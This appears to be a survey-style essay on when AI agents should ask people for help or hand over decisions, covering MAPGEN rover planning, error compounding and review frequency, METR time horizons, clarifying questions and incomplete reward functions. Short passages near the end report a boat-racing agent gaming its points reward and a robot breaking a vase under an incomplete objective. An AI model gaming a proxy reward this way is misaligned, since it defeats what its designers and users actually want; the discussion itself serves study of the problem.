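The results also give no reason to think a person would do better. They describe the problem itself, and nobody has shown that people can find optimal plans where computers can't. A dispatcher planning a route with 40 stops also relies on rules of thumb.

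But the dispatcher can change the problem by dropping a delivery, extending a deadline, or accepting any route that finishes by six o'clock. An agent may see that such a change would help but lack the authority to make it. It is then more useful for the agent to ask the dispatcher "May I move the 4 o'clock delivery to tomorrow?" than "What is the best route?"

According to *Autonomous Systems*, agents also cope with complexity by using rules of thumb, following plan outlines prepared in advance, and planning only a limited number of steps ahead. Planning a few steps ahead may be enough for a simple safety goal such as avoiding harmful states.

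Zilberstein proposes that a planner should prioritize staying in a live state over reaching the goal efficiently. He suggests that a fairly small plan can often cover every safety problem even if it doesn't yet show how to reach the goal. An agent with such a plan could start work and ask for help later without risking a dead end. He presents this as a hypothesis, and it is less plausible where a distant consequence of an early step could ruin the task.

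### How people and software planned for the Mars rovers

NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, and staff on Earth had to write a new plan of activities for each Martian day. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, 2005) describes the software that helped them.

Scientists deliberately requested more observations than a rover had resources for, so each plan had to leave some out. The plan also had to follow safety rules, such as not moving the arm while driving, and meet the scientists' requirements for the day, such as a gap of at least 30 minutes between measurements. During the main mission, staff had 19.5 hours to analyse the previous day's data, agree on the plan, turn it into commands and send them.

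#### What each side did

MAPGEN kept track of the constraints. When a human planner moved an activity, the software held it within the permitted times and shifted other activities as needed. It kept these changes small so the plan stayed close to the one the planner knew. It could also look for a place to put a new activity. The software left an activity out if fitting it in took more effort than an allowance based on its priority.

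The human planner chose what to add, suggested times and judged the quality of the result. There were three main levels of automation:

- MAPGEN could plan everything at once.
- It could fit a few selected observations into the existing plan.
- It could place a single activity as close as possible to a time the planner suggested.

#### Why NASA did not automate the whole plan

Bresina and colleagues report that the command to plan everything produced plans that were close to optimal in the number of observations they included. Staff rarely used it, for two reasons.

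One reason was that the human planner had to defend the plan at a meeting of scientists and engineers and sign off on it. In early tests, people found it too hard to analyse a complete automatic plan under time pressure. The other reason was that NASA couldn't encode everything that made a plan good. For instance, a scientist could specify that a spectrometer reading had to happen between 10:00 and 15:00, but not that it should be as near noon as possible. The software also had no information about which combinations of cuts would disappoint the scientists least.

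Staff usually added a few observations at a time instead. The final plan was similar, but they understood each addition and had a complete plan ready at almost any point.

MAPGEN is only weak evidence that people handle complexity better than software does. The software did most of the searching, while the people supplied preferences it lacked and were responsible for the result. The account also comes from the system's developers, who report no measurements comparing the jointly built plans with the automatic ones.

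The case is better evidence of how a person can help. When MAPGEN couldn't fit an activity in, its explanation could list hundreds of conflicting constraints, and only its developers used such explanations when building plans. Bresina and colleagues later found a way to shorten these lists, typically by a factor of ten. Users wanted to ask about trade-offs, such as what they would have to remove to let the rover drive further. An agent that can't fit everything in could ask a person what to remove. MAPGEN never asked for help while it was planning, but a designer could use a limit on effort like MAPGEN's to trigger that question when the search for an important activity takes too long.

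### How small errors add up over a long task

An agent with a good plan may still fail to carry it out. Suppose a software agent has to make 200 changes to a program, it gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If errors are independent, its chance of getting all 200 right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Now suppose somebody checks the work after every 20 steps, always detects an error, and has the agent redo any block that contains one. A block succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so it takes 1.22 attempts on average. The agent finishes the job in about 12 blocks instead of 10. If the only check came at the end, the agent would have to do the whole job about seven and a half times on average.

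#### How often to check

Frequent checks reduce the amount of work to redo, but each one has a cost. The table gives the average total cost of the job, with the cost of one step as the unit:

| Steps between checks | If a check costs 1 | If a check costs 10 | If a check costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 243 | 442 | 2,433 |
| 20 | 257 | 367 | 1,467 |
| 50 | 337 | 397 | 992 |
| 100 | 552 | 601 | 1,093 |
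| 200 | 1,500 | 1,567 | 2,239 |

An automated test that uses about as many resources as one step should run at least once every ten steps. A review by a person may use as many resources as 100 steps, in which case checking every 50 steps is the best choice in the table. Checking more often uses more resources than it saves, even with a reviewer who never makes a mistake.

#### When the check misses errors

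Real checks miss some errors. If each check in the 20-step example misses 20% of the faulty blocks, the chance that the whole job is free of errors falls from 100% to about 65%. If each check misses half, the chance is 35%.

An agent that checks its own work may do even worse. If it has misread what a function does, it will probably misread it again when it checks, and approve the faulty code. A person who makes different mistakes from the agent helps, as does a test that runs the program and compares the output with a known answer.

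#### When errors have a common cause

The 13% figure depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the agent understands nine jobs out of ten and gets 99.9% of their steps right, but misunderstands something in the tenth and gets only 90.9% right. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, but it completes about 74% of jobs without an error, because most of the errors fall in the same few jobs.

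Redoing failed blocks works much less well in those jobs. Each block would take nearly seven attempts on average if the agent's mistakes were still partly random, and retrying would never work if the misunderstanding made the agent repeat the same mistake every time.

This suggests that repeated failure is a simple signal for a handover. If errors are independent, a block of 20 steps fails three times in a row only about 0.6% of the time. After three failures, the agent should suspect that its approach is wrong and ask a person to review it instead of trying a fourth time.

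### How long a task agents can manage

The most widely cited measurements of how agents perform on longer tasks come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert takes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human's time.

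In its May 2026 update, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest horizon METR's tasks can reliably measure. The 80% horizon was much shorter. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports it second-hand as over three hours.

If errors occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or at least five hours for Mythos Preview. The gap was even wider for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, where a constant rate would predict about 93 minutes at 80%. These agents fail at some short tasks and complete some very long ones, so length alone evidently doesn't determine whether they succeed.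 This pattern fits the idea that many of their errors have a common cause.

A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean someone can safely leave the agent alone for 16 hours of work. A METR-style curve that passes through 16 hours at 50% reliability and 3 hours at 80% reaches 99% at about four minutes. That point is too far outside the curve's trustworthy range for the exact number to be reliable, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as a user demands more reliability.

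The measurements are also noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He adds that the tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while real office work often depends on other people and has changing goals.

#### Evidence from real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that agents do much worse in practice. He compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds far shorter horizons on the companies' real work. He also writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart suggest.

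People at Anthropic remain closely involved in the agents' work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026, was told that research there advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work. METR still estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, agents can be very useful on long projects well before they can complete them alone.

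### When a person improves the result

The reason to involve a person is that they may be better than the agent at planning the work, dividing it into parts, or checking it.

The evidence for involving a human is weakest for planning. Chess programs outplay people, and MAPGEN alone could fit nearly the maximum number of observations into a day. If a problem has clear rules and a measurable goal, more computing time or a better algorithm usually helps more than a person's attention. The case for involving a person is stronger when the work calls for judgement about which approach is promising.

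METR has tried to measure that claim in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors spent roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each 1% increase in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

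This supports using an agent for the cheaper improvements and a person for the harder ones, at least in that contest, though the cost of the human work is very uncertain. The agents started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so the easy gains were gone. The Decoder notes that newer models could change the result.

Dividing the work can help even if the person has no better plan for the parts. Someone who knows what a report is for can ask for the data first, check that they cover the right years, and only then have the agent write the analysis. As in the compounding example, an error in the data then means redoing one block of work instead of the whole report. The agent may be able to propose these divisions, and then the person only has to correct them.

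Whether a person or a program checks better depends on the kind of result. A program can verify that a timetable has no clashes far more quickly and reliably than a person. The quality of a research idea is harder to check automatically. In METR's contest, a timer could show whether a change sped up training, but the project's maintainer assessed the ideas. The Decoder reports that he considered about 70% of the agents' ideas usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

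Automated checks also reduce the value of human review. In the 20-step example, a block has an 18% chance of containing an error. If an undetected error causes a loss of 200 and a reviewer catches 80% of errors, a review prevents an average loss of about 29, which is more than its cost of 20. Suppose the agent first runs tests that catch 60% of faulty blocks and redoes those blocks until they pass. The blocks then have only an 8% chance of containing an error, so the same review prevents an average loss of about 13, which is less than its cost. The review would keep more of its value if the reviewer were especially good at finding errors the tests miss.

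The strongest argument against a handover is that the person may approve work they can't assess. A reviewer given several thousand changed lines late in the day may catch very little, and the approval can make everyone else less careful. The same problem arises when a coding agent asks its user to choose between two technical designs, which is the most common reason Claude Code stops. If the user can't tell which design is better, asking them adds delay without making an error less likely. The agent would do better to build a small version of each, measure them, and ask the user only about a difference they can judge, such as whether a faster program is worth a higher monthly bill.

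## When the instruction is vague or incomplete

A user who can't judge between two technical designs can still say which months a sales report should cover. If they forgot to mention the months, the agent has an underspecified task: the instruction leaves out something the agent needs to do the task as the person wants. The person knows what is missing or could readily say, so *h*, their chance of deciding wrongly, is usually low. (Some goals are beyond the person's ability to state too, which is a different problem.)

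In *ADEPTS*, D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) point out that users may give vague or incomplete instructions because they don't realise something is missing, don't know what the agent can and can't do, or use words with more than one meaning.

### Four kinds of gap

- The wording may be ambiguous. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, imagine an agent that takes 30 actions to build the wrong table for a quarterly report, because the user meant fiscal quarters and not calendar quarters.
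- A detail may be missing. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't say where the dataset is, an example that Pu, Lee and colleagues give in *LHAW* (2026).
- The user may not state a constraint. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, use a scheduling task whose full instruction forbids the agent to use tools that expose credentials. Another version of the same task leaves out the ban.
- The user may not state a preference. Someone who writes "find me a shirt" probably cares about the colour, as Matsnev notes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026).

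An agent can often detect ambiguous wording before it starts by listing what the words could mean. It usually discovers a missing detail when it reaches the step that requires it. Unstated constraints and preferences are harder to detect because the agent can finish the task without knowing them. For example, it can buy a shirt without knowing which colour the user wants, and a meeting invitation won't show that the agent opened a file of credentials while preparing it.

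### What a clarifying question is worth

Suppose the agent estimates a 70% chance that "quarterly" means fiscal quarters and a 30% chance that it means calendar quarters. A wrong guess leads to 60 minutes of rework, and a question takes 5 minutes, including the wait. If the agent guesses fiscal quarters, the expected time lost is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes. If it asks and the user answers correctly, the time lost is 5 minutes, so it should ask.

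If the agent is 95% sure, guessing has an expected loss of only 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes. It should then proceed and state its assumption in the report so that the user can correct it. Guessing and asking have the same expected loss when the chance of a wrong guess is 5/60, or about 8%. This is the basic rule with *p* as the chance of choosing the wrong reading and *h* set to zero.

D'Oro and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an agent should clarify the user's goal whenever uncertainty could change the outcome. That standard applies in the 95% case, but the agent would have to ask 20 times, which would take 100 minutes, to prevent one mistake that would lose 60 minutes.

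An agent should sometimes act on the less likely reading of an instruction because a mistake would do less harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clear out" a folder, and there is a 70% chance that they want the files deleted and a 30% chance that they want them archived. Deleting files the user wanted to keep wastes 60 minutes, while archiving files the user wanted to delete wastes 2. The expected loss is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes for deleting and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 minutes for archiving. The agent should therefore archive the files without asking and tell the user it has done so.

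These calculations require a probability for each reading and a loss for each mistake. The agent cannot estimate either until it recognises that the instruction has more than one reading.

### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the next action

An agent shopping for "a shirt" might report 50% confidence because the shop's search page is confusing, or because the user never mentioned a colour. The user can help much more in the second case, but a single confidence score doesn't distinguish between them. Matsnev's solution is to have the model report two scores. It needs only a change to the prompt, which makes the model go through these steps before each action:

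1. The model reasons about the situation.
2. It rates its doubt about the request from 0 to 1 and explains the rating. A 0 means that the instruction has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means that it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 means that critical details are missing.
3. It chooses an action. If its doubt about the request is 0.5 or higher, that action must be a request for clarification.
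4. It rates its confidence that the action will help to complete the task.

The scores and explanations stay in the record that the model sees at later steps.

Matsnev tested this on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Half the tasks were missing a detail, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. If the agent asked for clarification about one of these, it received the full instruction. The two comparison methods also told the model to ask about unclear goals, but they used a single confidence score. Only one of them kept past scores in the record.

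The main measure was F1, which is 1 for perfect performance. It combines two shares: how many of the tasks the agent asked about were really incomplete, and how many of the incomplete tasks it asked about. These are averages over five models, each of which attempted 100 tasks per method in each simulation:

| Method | F1, shop | F1, household | Tasks completed, shop | Tasks completed, household |
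|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, not kept | 0.18 | 0.39 | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| One score, kept | 0.21 | 0.50 | 7.9% | 41.1% |
| Two scores | 0.46 | 0.68 | 10.3% | 37.3% |

Two scores were clearly better than one at identifying incomplete tasks, but the comparison methods were weak. Half the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that asked every time would have an F1 of 0.67. Accuracy is a fairer measure here because F1 gives no credit for not asking when the instruction is complete. The two-score agents were right about whether to ask in 68% of household tasks but only 49% of shop tasks, where asking every time would be right in 50%.

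Better detection also didn't lead to more completed tasks. Across all of Matsnev's tests, including three with unaltered instructions, average success fell slightly, from 28.6% with one score that wasn't kept to 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev attributes this to the model spending part of a limited reasoning budget on rating the request, but with about 2,500 runs per method, the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.1 had a larger drop on a set of simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%.

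The right threshold for asking depends on the model. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about fewer than 4% of the incomplete household tasks. The same change improved DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88, because that model had been asking too often.

### Choosing questions by information gain

Once an agent has decided to ask, it still has to choose a question. Information theory offers a way to compare the candidates. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on is

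*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

in units called bits. If a customer could equally well mean any of four products, the entropy is 2 bits. A question that divides them into two pairs, such as "black or white?", leaves 1 bit, so its information gain is 1 bit. Asking whether the customer means one particular product gains 0.81 bits on average. "Can you tell me more?" gains nothing if the reply fits all four equally well.

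An agent can't do this calculation exactly when the user could want almost anything and reply in any words. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead train a small language model, the clarifier, to produce informative questions. The clarifier works alongside the agent. After each tool call, it looks at the result and decides whether to ask the user something. Its training has five steps:

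1. The clarifier writes several candidate questions for the same point in a conversation.
2. A simulated user, which has the full goal, answers each one. It gives details only if the question is specific and relevant, so vague questions earn little.
3. The clarifier calculates how probable it finds the text of the true goal, first without the question and answer and then with them.
4. The increase is the question's reward. Asking nothing earns zero, and a question that makes the true goal less probable earns a negative reward.
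5. Training makes questions with above-average rewards more likely.

In symbols, the reward is

*R* = (1/*L*) [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)]

where *G* is the text of the true goal, *L* is its length in tokens (words or parts of words), *x* is the conversation so far, and *Q* and *A* are the question and answer. By step 200 of training, the average reward was about 0.15, so a typical question and answer made each token of the goal about 16% more probable.

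Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on 500 simulated customer-service conversations for a retailer, then tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with this one, which asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger clarifier without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the average success rate with it was 23.0%.

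Whether the clarifier helped depended on the reward used to train it. In tests with one of the agents, success was 15.4% without a clarifier and 17.8% with the trained one. Success fell to 13.2% when the reward was instead another model's rating of each question, and to 12.8% when it was the goal's probability after the answer, without comparison to its probability before.

These gains are modest, and most came from the airline tasks, where the average improvement of 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three tasks per agent. However, there was little to gain, since the agent that reached 17.8% with the clarifier reached only 18.0% when it had the complete instruction from the start. Most of its failures were therefore not caused by missing information.

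As Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions per task, success improved up to a point and then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the additional exchanges distracted the agent.

The reward also doesn't depend on the stakes. Two readings with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 have an entropy of 0.88 bits whether a wrong guess wastes an hour or a minute, so a designer would have to combine information gain with an estimate of the loss from a wrong guess. Another limitation is that the clarifier can only ask after a tool call, which is too late if the first call sends a payment.

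### How often agents ask

To measure whether an agent asks when it should, a tester needs tasks with a known gap. Pu and colleagues make them from complete tasks in three steps:

1. A language model marks each piece of information in the instruction and estimates how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it.
2. The software deletes one or two pieces, usually ones that are critical and hard to guess. It can also replace them with vague words.
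3. Agents attempt the altered task several times. If they always fail, the missing information is critical to the outcome. If they always succeed, the gap is harmless. Mixed results fall in between.

The third step also catches alterations that create a different but complete task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent has no reason to ask anything.

Pu and colleagues made 285 altered tasks this way. The 100 that involved using software tools were based on tasks that strong models could already do. Claude Opus 4.5 had completed every original in at least one of three tries. It completed 47% of the altered versions, and 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. Replacing a detail with vague words was sometimes worse than deleting it, because a phrase such as "the file" led agents to confidently assume the wrong thing.

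On these tasks, GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both improved by 32 percentage points. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and stayed at 79%.

Pu and colleagues also varied what Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user. When the prompt described a user who was waiting to answer, Sonnet asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, which raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a very busy user, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added about 0.06 points each, compared with 0.13 for the first 124. Sonnet seems to have dropped mainly its less useful questions, as an agent should when the user has little time to answer.

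Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on incomplete office tasks from a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When Pu and colleagues tested the same models on tasks from the same simulated company, the models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts, respectively. The two groups used different task selections and test set-ups, which evidently changed how often the models asked.

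GPT-5.2 asked more often than Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer of its sessions (3% versus 11%). The two models differ in many other ways, so asking may not explain the gap.

### When an answer is most useful

Gulati and colleagues also measured how the value of an answer changes as the work progresses. They took 84 of the altered tasks, stopped the agents from asking questions, and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions an agent typically needs with a full instruction. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three tries. "Input" means which data, files or tools to use, or where to find them.

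| Missing information | Full instruction | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, code repair | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

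In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal helped a lot at the start but little by the 30% mark. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents could find some of it by exploring. In the code-repair tasks, even an answer at the 90% mark was much better than none. Each row covers 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so a single combination changes a figure by 3 to 6 points.

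Gulati and colleagues' full results don't support the claim in their abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. In the code-repair rows above, late answers always helped. The clearest case of harm is for inputs, with 25% for answers at the 90% mark and 33% for no answer, a difference of about two combinations.

They explain the decline with a simple model. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of the agent's work by time *t* that depends on the missing information. The value of an answer at that time is then at most

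*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

because the agent can't take back work it has already committed to. In the quarterly report example, an answer is worth 18 minutes at the start. Once half the work is committed, it is worth at most 9. A question that costs 5 minutes stops being worthwhile when about 72% of the work is committed. The choice of goal affects nearly every action, so *C* rises quickly if the goal is missing. The location of a file affects only the steps that use it.

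When the agents could ask questions themselves, they tended to ask late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session and Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. Their evidence is indirect, because they recorded these questions on the office tasks, where the timing of an answer had no clear effect. Agents completed less than 30% of those tasks even with full instructions.

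Late answers also waste work. On the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0% when the answer came at the 10% mark to 21.7% at the 90% mark. This is an upper limit on the waste, since some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful.

### Results by model and by surrounding software

A language model acts through a harness, the software that assembles the information the model sees and runs its tools. Huang and colleagues tested five models in each of four harnesses to see how much the model and the harness each matter when an instruction is incomplete. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context (which includes the data sources and tools to use) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Each combination of model and harness attempted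 every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

They scored completion and compliance with the constraints separately, and counted a run as a success only if it achieved both:

| Version of the instruction | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not estimated |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
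| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal counted as a failure. The last column corrects for this by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness when given the complete instruction. This correction is optimistic, because it assumes a full answer and ignores any rule the agent broke before it asked. Even so, success stays far below 76.5%, mostly because the agents asked too rarely.

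The 0% for missing constraints overstates the agent's failure. In the scheduling example, the altered instruction told the agent to use any "validation material that appears useful", and the agent was then penalised for opening that material. An agent can't be expected to ask about a ban it has no reason to suspect. Designers should therefore build important limits into the software instead of relying on the agent to ask, as in the developer tools that let an organisation require approval for certain actions.

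GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna led on complete instructions but came fourth and fifth on the altered, incomplete versions, with average success of 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash led on these with 24.8%, followed by GLM-5.3 with 23.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 19.5%. The order stayed the same in the estimates that allow for answers.

Codex had the highest average success rate of the harnesses on the altered versions (22.2%), ahead of OpenClaw (20.7%), NullClaw (19.9%) and NanoBot (16.2%). But agents running in NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the others. In the estimates that account for answers to these questions, NullClaw moves from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead.

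The effect of a harness also depends on the model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A company should therefore retest how often its agent asks questions whenever it changes the harness or the model.

### Asking first or showing an attempt

Gulati and colleagues recommend that an agent check the goal within its first few actions. The agent could instead make an attempt that is easy to undo and show it to the user. None of these experiments compared the two directly, so the choice rests on reasoning about the drawbacks of each.

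One reason to try first is that some gaps don't matter. In 70 of the 285 altered tasks that Pu and colleagues made, the agents in the trials always worked out the missing information, so a question would have wasted the user's time. An attempt can also bring out preferences that the user didn't think to mention. A user who sees a blue shirt in the basket may realise they wanted a white one, which a question about size would not have revealed.

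In the quarterly report example, suppose the agent makes a sample page using fiscal quarters and keeps working while the user spends 2 minutes checking it. If the guess was wrong, the agent loses 8 minutes of work in all. The expected loss is 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 minutes, slightly less than the 5 minutes for asking a question and much less than the 18 for finishing the whole report on a guess.

Small changes reverse this result. If the two readings are equally likely, starting with a sample takes 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. It should also ask if a useful sample would take 20 minutes to make. The sample helps only if the user looks at it before the report is finished. If there is an even chance that they won't, the expected time rises above 10 minutes.

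Asking first is also better when the attempt would have effects the agent can't undo. An agent can delete a draft or restore a file from a copy, but it can't unsend an email. Sometimes it can stop just before the irreversible step, for example by showing the user the email before sending it.

An agent can sometimes ask a question and keep working while it waits for the answer. Here, it can ask about the quarters straight away, then collect the monthly sales figures that it will need under either reading. This lowers the cost of delay, *d*, without basing any work on a guess, and it helps most when the user is slow to reply.

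## When the goal cannot be written down formally

A user can say in one word whether "quarterly" means fiscal or calendar quarters, but not what makes a house pleasant to live in or how to balance a week between work and family. People can often recognise a good result without being able to define one, so one clarifying question isn't enough. The agent has to keep learning about the goal as it works, and the person has to keep judging what it produces.

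### Designing a house

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six characteristics of a well-structured problem. The most important one here is a definite test that can be applied mechanically to any proposed solution, such as checking a timetable for clashes. The others require, roughly, that the problem solver can represent every relevant state, step and fact, can predict exactly what its actions will do, and needs only a practical amount of computation.

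The goals of a house design are never completely specified. The client tells the architect how many rooms the family needs and what the budget is, which Simon remarks the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting. Further conversation adds details but doesn't complete the goals. The range of options is also open, since the architect may think of a dome or a new material at any point. Even with finished plans, the architect can't fully predict how the building will turn out. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and New York's air changed the colour of the Seagram Building.

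Architects cope by dividing the design into parts they can test. The heating, for example, has to keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and an engineer can calculate whether it will. Simon concludes that the design problem is well structured in its parts but ill structured as a whole.

That suggests an agent could choose a boiler alone but should hand the client the choice between larger windows and lower heating bills, because no calculation determines which the client would prefer. The client's view may also change. *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (Pirolli, 1992) describes finding, refining and reformulating goals as part of the design task, so an answer from the first week may be out of date by the tenth.

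Simon also warns that later decisions can undo earlier ones without anyone noticing. The finished design may pass every test the architect remembers to apply and still violate a requirement set earlier. An agent can reduce this risk by recording each requirement the client approves and checking the whole design against the full list.

Simon argued that ill-structured problems have no sharp boundary with well-structured ones, and that a program could work on them by alternating between solving small problems and retrieving new requirements from memory. Current language models can do much of this. But memory can supply only general knowledge about houses and what the client has already revealed, so somebody still has to judge whether a particular house suits the family.

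### What a written objective leaves out

Designers often give an agent its goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward is in practice too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation, called a proxy.

 

An agent given a proxy for its intended goal pursues whatever the proxy rewards. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes an OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded the agent for points, and the agent learned to spin in circles around the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race.

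#### The parallel with contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function with a contract that pays a worker. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every situation, but such a contract is routinely impossible to write. Even an agreement that looks complete can leave out conditions. When a seller agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the parties probably don't mean to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

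Several reasons for gaps in contracts also apply to an agent's objective:

| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In an agent's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | The parties overlook a possible event | The designer overlooks a side effect |
| Covering it takes too much effort | The parties leave out unlikely events | The designer doesn't code for them |
| Nobody can specify it in a usable form | A court could not verify whether it happened | No known method can teach it to the agent |
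| Better information will come later | The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |

The first three gaps are unwelcome, but the fourth can be deliberate. A family that has never lived with a garden may do better to leave its design open until they have spent a summer in the house. In such cases, an agent should plan to hand over the decision once the person is able to make it.

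Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill many of the gaps without asking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, expecting that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Under law and custom, care for the vase would also be an implied term of the contract.

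A current language model has learned about such customs from text and would probably avoid the vase too. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe cases where custom gives no easy answer. The boxes may hold medical equipment that injured people need urgently, or the vase may be sacred to those same people. The agent then has good reason to ask a human, if there is time.

#### When one part is easier to measure

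An incomplete objective can also distort the work it does cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic research on teachers' pay. Teachers paid by test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can therefore produce better teaching than a precise incentive for one part of the job.

An assistant that organises a busy week and earns a reward for each free hour could score well by cancelling a family dinner. Its designer might do better to give free hours only a small reward, or to use them only to rule out impossible schedules, and let the user judge the rest.

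### Treating the stated objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat its stated objective as evidence about the true one, much as an architect might multiply a client's budget by 1.5 to estimate what the client will really spend. The agent relies on the stated objective mainly in the kinds of situation its designer had in mind.

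In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise. If it optimises the function exactly as written, it may drive into the lava.

Inverse reward design avoids this in four steps:

1. The agent considers many possible true objectives. Some penalise lava, some ignore it and some reward it.
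2. For each one, it calculates how well Alice's stated objective would have worked on her test maps.
3. It gives more probability to the true objectives under which her choice would have worked well.
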